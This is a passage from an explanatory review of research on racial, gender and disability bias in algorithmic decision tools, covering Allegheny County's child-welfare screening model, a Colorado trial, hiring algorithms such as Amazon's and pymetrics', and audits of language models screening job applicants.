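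The size of the effect is less certain. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* reports that a 2022 draft of the study found a significant effect only on the screening gap among the highest-risk reports, not on the overall gap. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says that high-risk gap fell by 83 percent, compared with 65 percent in the published paper. Two of the paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have interests in a data-analytics consulting company.

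### Removals from home

Investigators never see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. Before the tool, neglect reports about Black children led to removal within three months 3.7 percentage points more often than reports about white children. In the before-and-after comparison, this gap fell by 1.9 points.

To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which bypass the score. From 2015 to 2019, the racial gap in removals fell by about 1.8 points for neglect reports and 0.1 points for abuse reports. The difference of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap, is the estimated reduction due to the tool.

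This design, called difference-in-differences, accounts for other policies that changed the racial gap in removals, as long as they affected neglect and abuse reports alike. But the county no longer has abuse reports from before 2015, which leaves only 19 months of earlier data for checking whether the gaps for neglect and abuse reports moved together. The estimate is also imprecise, because the data are consistent with anything from a 3.5-point reduction to almost no change.

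### Did the decisions improve?

A gap can narrow because workers make better decisions, or because they make equally bad ones about everyone. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of apparent mistake. One was dismissing a report about a child who entered foster care within six months. The other was an investigation that seemed unnecessary, which they measured in two ways:

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, with tool | Black, before | Black, with tool |
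|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child entered foster care | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All of these shares fell. Among abuse reports, where the tool was not used, both kinds of seemingly unnecessary investigation became more common, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. Among the highest-scoring families, workers missed fewer children in danger but also investigated more families whose children then stayed at home. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others went through an unnecessary investigation.

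The share of missed cases fell by 22 percent for reports about white children and 11 percent for reports about Black children. The researchers think the tool disproportionately added white families at high risk of removal to those investigated. If so, the gap narrowed partly because the county overlooked fewer white children, which fits Baron and colleagues' suggestion that Michigan's agencies were leaving white children in danger.

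Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the gap between Black and white reports with the same potential for later maltreatment, measured by foster care within six months. The county does not assign reports to screeners at random, so the researchers could give only a range. The gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 percent before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 percent afterwards, which means roughly 70 percent of the unequal treatment remained on this measure.

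Hospital records are a more independent check on the scores than foster care placements, which officials decide. Child Welfare Monitor describes a 2020 study in which the developers calculated scores for 47,305 children reported before the tool existed. Children in the top 5 percent of scores had 14.5 hospital visits for injuries per 100, compared with 4.9 in the lower-scoring half. For injuries linked to abuse, the rates were 2.0 and 0.2. The score is therefore related to harm, but these figures combine all races, so they cannot show whether a given score means the same danger for Black and white children.

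### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and each household stayed in the same group for any later reports. The trial covered 4,681 children.

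The tool based its scores mostly on past contact with child protection. It had no default decision. Workers did not have to consult it, but they did in at least 73 percent of cases. Vaithianathan's team built this tool too, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and used hospital records to measure harm.

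Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. Chance could plausibly explain that difference (p = 0.07). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). According to Child Welfare Monitor, the reduction in injuries was 32 percent in a 2022 draft, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

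Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate within each range of scores. They did not do it by investigating more families, or more of those with high scores. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often when they had the tool. Grimon and Mills think the tool may have saved workers from searching through old records and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

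Teams without the tool investigated Black children with below-median scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with below-median scores, while teams with the tool investigated the two groups at similar rates. This result is uncertain because the trial included only about 170 Black children, under 4 percent of the sample, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. A rate of 50 percent measured in 23 children could easily be off by 20 points, and the uncertainty is greater because siblings share a decision. The 60-point gap is also many times larger than the gaps in Allegheny County and Michigan, which suggests that chance exaggerated it.

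### What if the tool had decided alone?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. They found that the racial gap in investigation rates was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 when workers made the decisions with the tool's help.

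The county then pointed out errors in the data and supplied a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in an *Extended Analysis*, with these results for neglect reports between 2015 and 2018:

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
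| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, high-risk default only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

With the corrected data, a threshold of 15 would have led the county to investigate 59 percent of these children, so it no longer matches the 47 percent whom workers investigated. But the conclusion does not depend on that threshold. If the county had investigated only the 27 percent whom the tool marked for a default investigation, the racial gap would still have been wider than it was under the workers' decisions.

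In the corrected data, the gap also changed little after the tool came into use. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a 3.3-point reduction, but the two studies cover different years, and one counts children while the other counts reports.

The correction also reversed the finding on accuracy. The original paper reported that the tool's decisions were accurate more often than the workers', by 4.5 percentage points. In the new data the workers were ahead by 2 points, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The corrected figures do not support Child Welfare Monitor's suggestion, based on the original result, that workers might be giving up accuracy to reduce racial gaps.

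Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021. Many said the tool ignored the current allegation and scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies. In one case, a family with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental-health services scored 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve nothing. Five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, although most interviewees denied basing decisions on race. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, so they suggest but cannot prove why workers narrowed the gap.

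Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. That is a good answer to anyone who cites the 20-point gap as the tool's effect on Allegheny's families, but Cheng and colleagues did not make that claim and acknowledge that the county has ruled out full automation. Their result still matters if an agency wants to make scores more binding, for example to save money. Grimon and Mills found a similar danger in Colorado, where ranking families by score alone would have produced larger gaps in investigations for Hispanic and low-income children than workers did unaided.

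### How the same tool can narrow a gap and widen it

Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white families, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. This table shows how many it investigates under three invented arrangements:

| Who decides | Black, high score (of 40) | Black, lower score (of 60) | White, high score (of 20) | White, lower score (of 80) | Overall, Black and white |
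|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without the tool | 28 | 24 | 10 | 28 | 52% and 38% |
| Workers with the tool | 30 | 18 | 15 | 24 | 48% and 39% |
| Tool alone | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40% and 20% |

Giving workers the tool narrows the overall gap between Black and white families' investigation rates from 14 points to 9. Without it, workers investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 50 percent of high-scoring white families, and the tool removes that 20-point gap. Relying on the tool's score alone also treats families with the same score identically, but it widens the overall gap to 20 points because twice as many Black families as white families have high scores.

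Two studies, one by Rittenhouse and colleagues and one by Grimon and Mills, mainly compared workers who had a tool with workers who did not, and found smaller racial gaps with the tool. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with workers using it, and found a smaller gap among the workers. Both findings can be true in the same county because they come from different comparisons.

Neither comparison shows whether the remaining gap is fair. If high scores reflect danger equally well for both groups, investigating more Black families may protect more Black children. But if scores are higher partly because poor families have longer records with public agencies, as the ACLU's audit suggests, families whose children face the same risk can be treated differently even when families with the same score are treated alike.

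### When screeners resisted a wrong score

For more than a year after the tool's launch, a technical fault fed some wrong information into Allegheny's model, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether screeners followed the tool blindly.

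Researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one for investigation, and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who saw no scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners sent families who should have had the high-risk default for investigation about as often as when the default appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

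Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than too low, and clearly discounted high ones only at the top of the scale. When an inflated score wrongly triggered a default investigation, they still investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all reports with that default. Families with inflated mid-range scores were therefore less protected from the tool's errors than children whose danger it had missed.

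De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial gaps during this period. They think screeners caught errors because they could still hear the caller's account and read the original records, and because they had learned the job without a score. That last advantage may disappear as those screeners leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced screeners' decisions follow the scores more closely than those of colleagues who worked there before the tool, though it found no evidence that the effect of experience depended on the child's race.

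## Do hiring tools trained on past hiring repeat its bias?

Some do, and they can make the bias worse. When researchers trained a conventional résumé-ranking model on one large company's records, it gave Black and Hispanic applicants less than half the share of interviews that the company's recruiters had given them. But adding one term to the model's formula raised their share well above the recruiters'. In one field experiment, a commercial tool scored women and minority applicants higher than professional recruiters did. How biased a tool is depends a lot on which human decisions it is trained on.

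### What a tool learns at each stage

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a Fortune 500 company that receives about 200 applications per opening and rejects 95 percent of applicants on their résumés alone. It cites a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Most hiring algorithms are used at this early stage, when there are too many applicants for anyone to consider carefully.

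| Stage | What the tool typically learns from | Who scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Résumés of past candidates | People who resemble them |
| Résumé ranking | Past decisions to interview or hire | People like those the employer chose |
| Games and tests | Results of current employees | People who play as the employees do |
| Recorded interviews | Experts' ratings of earlier answers | People whose answers resemble highly rated ones |

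Even small employers depend on such tools, because job platforms like LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to recommend applicants. (Which people see a job ad in the first place is a separate problem.)

Developers commonly train résumé-ranking models to predict whether a recruiter will interview an applicant. Another common target is whether the employer will hire the applicant, with everyone who never got an interview counted as a failure. Li and colleagues avoid both targets because each treats a recruiter's rejection as evidence that the applicant was unsuitable. They also mention an audit that found the two things one screening model favoured most were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

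### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known failure. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story, draws on five unnamed people familiar with the project. In 2014, a team in Edinburgh began building software to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

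Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

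Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally. But other words can act as proxies for gender, so a model that ignores "women's" can still favour "executed", which is more common on men's résumés. The edits could not rule out more proxies among thousands of terms.

The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results seemed almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin does not say how much the models penalised women, or compare the models' bias with that of Amazon's recruiters. The story is good evidence of how a model can pick up bias, but we can't tell from it whether the tool was more biased than the people it was meant to help.

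### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Li and colleagues could make that comparison. They had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

They first trained a conventional model on applicants the company had interviewed before 2018, to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They then had the model choose among the later applicants, taking as many as the recruiters had. After every 100 applications, they added the known results for its choices to the training data and retrained the model.

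A model like this picks whoever has the best predicted chance today. If the company has interviewed few people with a certain background, the prediction for them is little better than a guess. If that guess is low, the model passes them over and never gets the data that would correct the guess.

The second model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + α × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

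x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, and x̄ is the average of those numbers. V adds up how much past examples varied on each characteristic, so it grows as data accumulate. B is therefore large for someone who is unusual in ways the training data rarely cover. The weight α sets how much B counts toward the score. The researchers used 1.96, which makes the score the top of a 95 percent confidence range. In effect, the model ranks people by how good they might plausibly turn out to be.

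Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant attended a community college, and 20 of 1,000 past interviewees did. B is 0.22 for an applicant who attended one and 0.005 for an applicant who did not. If the company interviews another 100 people from community colleges, B for the next such applicant falls to 0.09. The model's choices then depend more on how those 100 people did, and if they did badly, it will choose fewer applicants from community colleges.

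These were the results for 2018 and 2019:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13% | 29% | 58% | |
| The company's recruiters | 9% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4% | 40% | 56% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24% | 33% | 43% | 27% |
| Model with bonus, without race or sex as inputs | 14% | 23% | 63% | Slightly under 27% |
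| Conventional model with racial quotas | 19% | 24% | 58% | About 10% |

The conventional model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it more than halved the share of chosen candidates who were Black or Hispanic. The model with the bonus was nearly as good at finding hires and raised that share to 24 percent. Both models chose a higher share of women (41 and 38 percent) than the recruiters did (34 percent), so training on past decisions did not hurt every underrepresented group.

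The first version with a bonus used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, so an employer that adopted it could face a claim of disparate treatment. Removing those inputs eliminated much of the gain for Black and Hispanic applicants, though they still made up a larger share of the applicants selected than when recruiters chose.

The hiring rates are estimates. Some applicants were never interviewed, so the researchers inferred how they would have done from interviewed applicants with similar records. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters were acting on information missing from the data, but there was little sign of this. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose.

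Another test looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5 percent of these applicants whom the model with the bonus scored highly and 6.3 percent of the rest. High scorers were also more often Black or Hispanic, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The test gave much stronger evidence that following the conventional model would reduce the Black and Hispanic share.

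"Quality" here also means that this company's managers made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the managers were biased, both models learned to predict biased decisions. The company had performance ratings for only 180 of the hires in the analysis. Among them, the people recruiters were most likely to pick were less likely to earn a top rating, so there is no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were more likely to get and accept an offer in order to find better workers.

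Interviewing a more diverse group of applicants does not always lead to more diverse hires. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) examined a common rule that makes an algorithm select men and women equally, using data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms. The rule did not make the workforce more diverse when the algorithm ranked applicants much as the managers did. The women it adds to a shortlist then tend to be applicants the managers would also rank low, so few of them are hired.

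### Game-based tests at 156 employers

Some hiring tools score applicants on games, which contain no names, colleges or clubs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 4.2 million applications, made between 2018 and 2022, that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended 58 percent of applicants on average, and employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at their applications.

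American regulators use the four-fifths rule as a warning sign of disparate impact. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group and flags a ratio below 0.8, if chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But pooling jobs can hide large gaps. In this invented example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job:

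| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 75 | 65 | 1.15 |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 |

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6 percent of jobs failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3 percent failed it for Asian applicants. The failing jobs received 26 percent of the applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If these jobs had recommended both groups at the most favoured group's rate, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have passed. These gaps remained even though pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model. The counts cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race, so the true numbers are probably higher.

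This disparity was measured in real decisions, but its cause is less clear. The models favored people who resembled existing staff, which could easily carry over an employer's earlier preferences. But the researchers had no data on whether the games predict good work, or on whom the employers would have chosen without them.

When employers use the same vendor, their decisions also become linked, so one tool can shut a person out of many more companies than a single biased recruiter could. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. In Kline and colleagues' audit of large American employers, by contrast, rejections by different companies looked independent.

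### Experiments with real applicants

Automated assessment can also change who applies. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a web developer job and invited 726 interested people to answer written interview questions. They told some, chosen at random, that AI would assess their answers, and others that a hiring team would. Among those told to expect a hiring team, 52 percent of women and 60 percent of men completed the interview. Among those told to expect AI, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. In a separate survey, women in technology expected more bias from human assessors than from AI.

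The researchers then had technology workers rate the applications. These evaluators scored women lower than men when they could see names, and equally when they could not. Showing them the AI tool's scores alongside the names also closed the gap. AI's combined effects on applicants and evaluators raised women's representation at the 90th percentile of evaluated applicants by 160 percent.

A larger experiment found that an interview's format can drive applicants away. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs to different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 percent took part. Only 40 percent of those asked to do a recorded interview, in which they answered set questions alone, completed it. Men completed recorded interviews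 5 percentage points more often than women, although men and women confirmed their interest at similar rates. Telling applicants that AI would assess them did not narrow this gap, so the 2024 result may not hold for every kind of interview.

A commercial tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool, which uses an older kind of language model than today's chatbots use, analysed only the transcripts. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated for skills such as communication, so it was not copying one employer's hires. Among the quarter of applicants with the highest scores, men made up 63 percent when recruiters did the scoring and 48 percent when the tool did. Underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 30 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 37 percent of the tool's.

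These figures alone can't show whether the recruiters underrated women and minorities or the tool overrated them. Avery and colleagues therefore checked LinkedIn a year later. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on the tool were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. But more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies are customers of the interview platform, so some applicants may have got those jobs by passing the same tool elsewhere. Being hired also doesn't show that someone does the job well.

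### Age and disability

There is much less evidence on age and disability. In a lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, applicants allege that its tools discriminated on both grounds, among others, but their allegations do not measure how the tools treat people.

In the recorded-interview experiment, the interview may have put off older applicants more than others. Among applicants with at least 14 years of relevant experience, 89 percent confirmed their interest when that was all they had to do, but only 36 percent completed a recorded interview. That is a drop of 53 percentage points, compared with 45 for all applicants. But experience is only a rough guide to age, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

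For disabled applicants, the risk depends on what a test measures. A game that measures processing speed could penalise someone whose disability slows their responses, even if the job does not require speed. Software that scores only a transcript does not judge a person's face or tone of voice, but it may transcribe unusual speech badly and then score the errors. The main results of the pymetrics and recorded-interview studies do not cover disability, so they do not show how often either problem occurs.

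## Whom do language models favour when they screen job applicants?

Most recent language models slightly favour women and Black applicants over men and white applicants with the same qualifications, and they tend to mark down applicants who report a disability. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and social norms, made all three gaps larger. The favoured group can also change with the task, since some models are more willing to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man but recommend paying her less.

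### Swapping the name on an application

Language models are easy to audit because researchers can show a model the same application twice, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times without taking up any employer's time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large American employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call the candidate.

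Only pairs with two different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5, in a version from May 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It said yes only to the white name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percent

White names therefore got a callback 2.12 percentage points more often, close to the gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Later models from OpenAI and Meta gave different results:

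| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |

Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap between Black and white names. Two of the nine results are weak after adjusting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

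Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. Their audit can't test this, because the models also differ in size and original training data, and only one of them dates from before 2024.

### Before and after post-training

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) does this as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment.

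For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with randomly drawn education, grades, experience and skills, using government data on what the job requires. They wrote eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A short block near the top stated these traits explicitly. They then gave each model two candidates at a time and had it pick one, 70,800 times in all.

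The two candidates had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of identity from the effect of skill:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁ × (difference in sex) + β₂ × (difference in race) + β₃ × (difference in disability) + … 

The remaining terms cover qualifications and the order of the two résumés. Each β is the weight the models give to one characteristic. Across the 20 models with post-training, the weight was 0.119 for being a woman, 0.079 for being Black and −0.066 for being disabled. Raising e to these powers gives 1.13, 1.08 and 0.94. The models therefore chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In 100 choices between a man and a woman with the same qualifications, they would choose the woman about 53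 times. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black about as much as an extra eight months.

All 20 of these models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

Some developers publish both the pretrained version of a model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version after post-training. The two share an architecture and the same original training, so a difference in their choices must come from post-training. Wang and colleagues had ten such pairs. These are the average weights, with the second column calculated from their estimates:

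| Characteristic | Weight before post-training | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 |

Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability, even though developers use it partly to stop models from expressing prejudice.

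Post-training also made qualifications count for three to five times as much. The pretrained models chose almost at random, so they gave little weight to anything. Being a woman was worth 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 after it, and being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The penalty for disability fell on this measure, from 1.6 years to 0.9. Much of the effect of post-training was therefore to make the models respond more to the whole résumé, including the lines about identity. The fall does not help disabled applicants much, since no employer would use a screener that picks almost at random, and the post-trained models' penalty is larger in absolute terms.

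The comparison also measures the effect of post-training as a whole, so it cannot show whether the models gave more weight to identity because of material about fairness, or whether they would have done so after any training that taught them to read a résumé carefully.

### Why disabled applicants fare worse

These averages reflect two patterns. After post-training, the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, but marked them down when a résumé had no work history. Disabled candidates gained least from the extra credit and lost most from a missing work history. Their overall penalty without work experience was about 11 percent.

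The penalty was also larger in occupations where disabled people make up a higher share of workers. It was about 9 percent where that share was highest and 4 percent where it was lowest.

To find out why post-training affects the groups differently, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose developer publishes all its training data. Its post-training data include 110,295 examples about safety, of which 4.6 percent mention disability, 5.8 percent gender and 5.1 percent race. The difference is larger among examples that argue for a group's equality, with 34 percent fewer for disability than for gender and 40 percent fewer than for race.

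The researchers also looked inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. They changed one label on a candidate's résumé, for example from "no disability" to "disability", and measured how far this pushed the numbers towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer of the larger Olmo model, post-training had increased this effect by 0.27 for being a woman and 0.44 for being Black, but reduced it by 0.08 for being disabled. In the two other models they examined, the average change across layers was also lowest for disability.

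These findings fit the idea that models learn to favour the groups championed in their training data. But the evidence is a correlation across three groups in one set of data. Wang and colleagues did not run a stronger test, which would be to add more material about disability to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

### Unequal treatment or a correction?

Gao and colleagues argue that preferring a Black applicant to an otherwise identical white applicant is disparate treatment, and that a systematic preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

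The models' preference could also be read as partly making up for disadvantages elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. If most employers behave like this, a preference of 8 percent at one of them offsets only part of what a Black applicant loses at the others. The same degree may also be a sign of greater ability in someone who faced more obstacles to getting it, which could justify the preference. Wang and colleagues could not check this, because their candidates were invented and had no job performance to measure.

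The case for a correction is much stronger for race than for gender or disability. In the same review, employers already favoured women by 4 percent, so the models' 13 percent preference for them goes well beyond making up for a disadvantage at this stage of hiring. Disabled applicants faced the largest disadvantage, with 41 percent fewer positive responses from employers, but the models also penalised them, though far less than employers did.

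A correction would also depend on where discrimination happens. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of companies accounted for much of it, but a model applies the same preference even at a company that has never discriminated. The pattern looks to me like a side effect of training rather than a policy anyone chose.

### Different tasks, different winners

Audits that measure only interview decisions can miss a bias in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three separate questions about the same résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. On average, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. The average gap was under 3 cents on the dollar.

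Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer, which they call an "affirmative-action-like effect". Models may be less cautious when asked about salary, but the researchers did not test this.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in a larger experiment. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. Differences between racial groups varied more from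 model to model.

The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but their descriptions differed as well as their names. A female version might describe an "understanding" person and a "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" person and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the descriptions between men and women in 300 of the résumés, using the four models still available.

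When the wording stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three models playing an ordinary recruiter, and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the models played a senior expert, these changes clearly raised the estimate in only one model. Masculine wording raised it in every model and both roles. The main reported gap of up to 2.82 percent therefore overstates the effect of gender alone, although real résumés and references may also describe men and women differently.

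Other audits found little difference on average. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on résumés for jobs in India. It compared surnames associated with castes and tribes that have special protection under the constitution with other surnames, and found no significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Individual scores could still be far apart. One model gave the same IT résumé 55 points out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some went in the opposite direction, so they are not evidence of caste bias, but a gap that large could still harm an individual applicant.

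Combining groups can also hide a gap. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Wang and colleagues found no interaction between race and gender in their data, so An and colleagues' result may depend on the model or on how the researchers signalled race and gender.

### Job ads, dialect and similarity rankings

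The wording of a job ad can also affect a model's scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a candidate. Ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. This effect was between 0.65 and 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the gender effect, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the scores.

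The race result is more convincing than the gender result because each pair of ads in the race test had the same job title. In the gender test, the titles changed along with the wording, such as from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the models may have been reacting to the job itself. Kitahara and Yamaguchi work for the recruitment company Recruit. The models in their study have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

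A model can also infer race from a person's writing. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A model could therefore favour Black names in a paired audit, where every application uses standard English, and still disadvantage some Black applicants who write their own cover letters.

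Some screening systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. According to *BiasLab* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that such models favoured white names in 85 percent of cases and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Training that makes a chatbot's answers more careful may do little to reduce bias in a system that only measures similarity. An employer therefore can't assume that a product based on a language model favours the same applicants as recent chatbots do.

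### Telling a model to be fair

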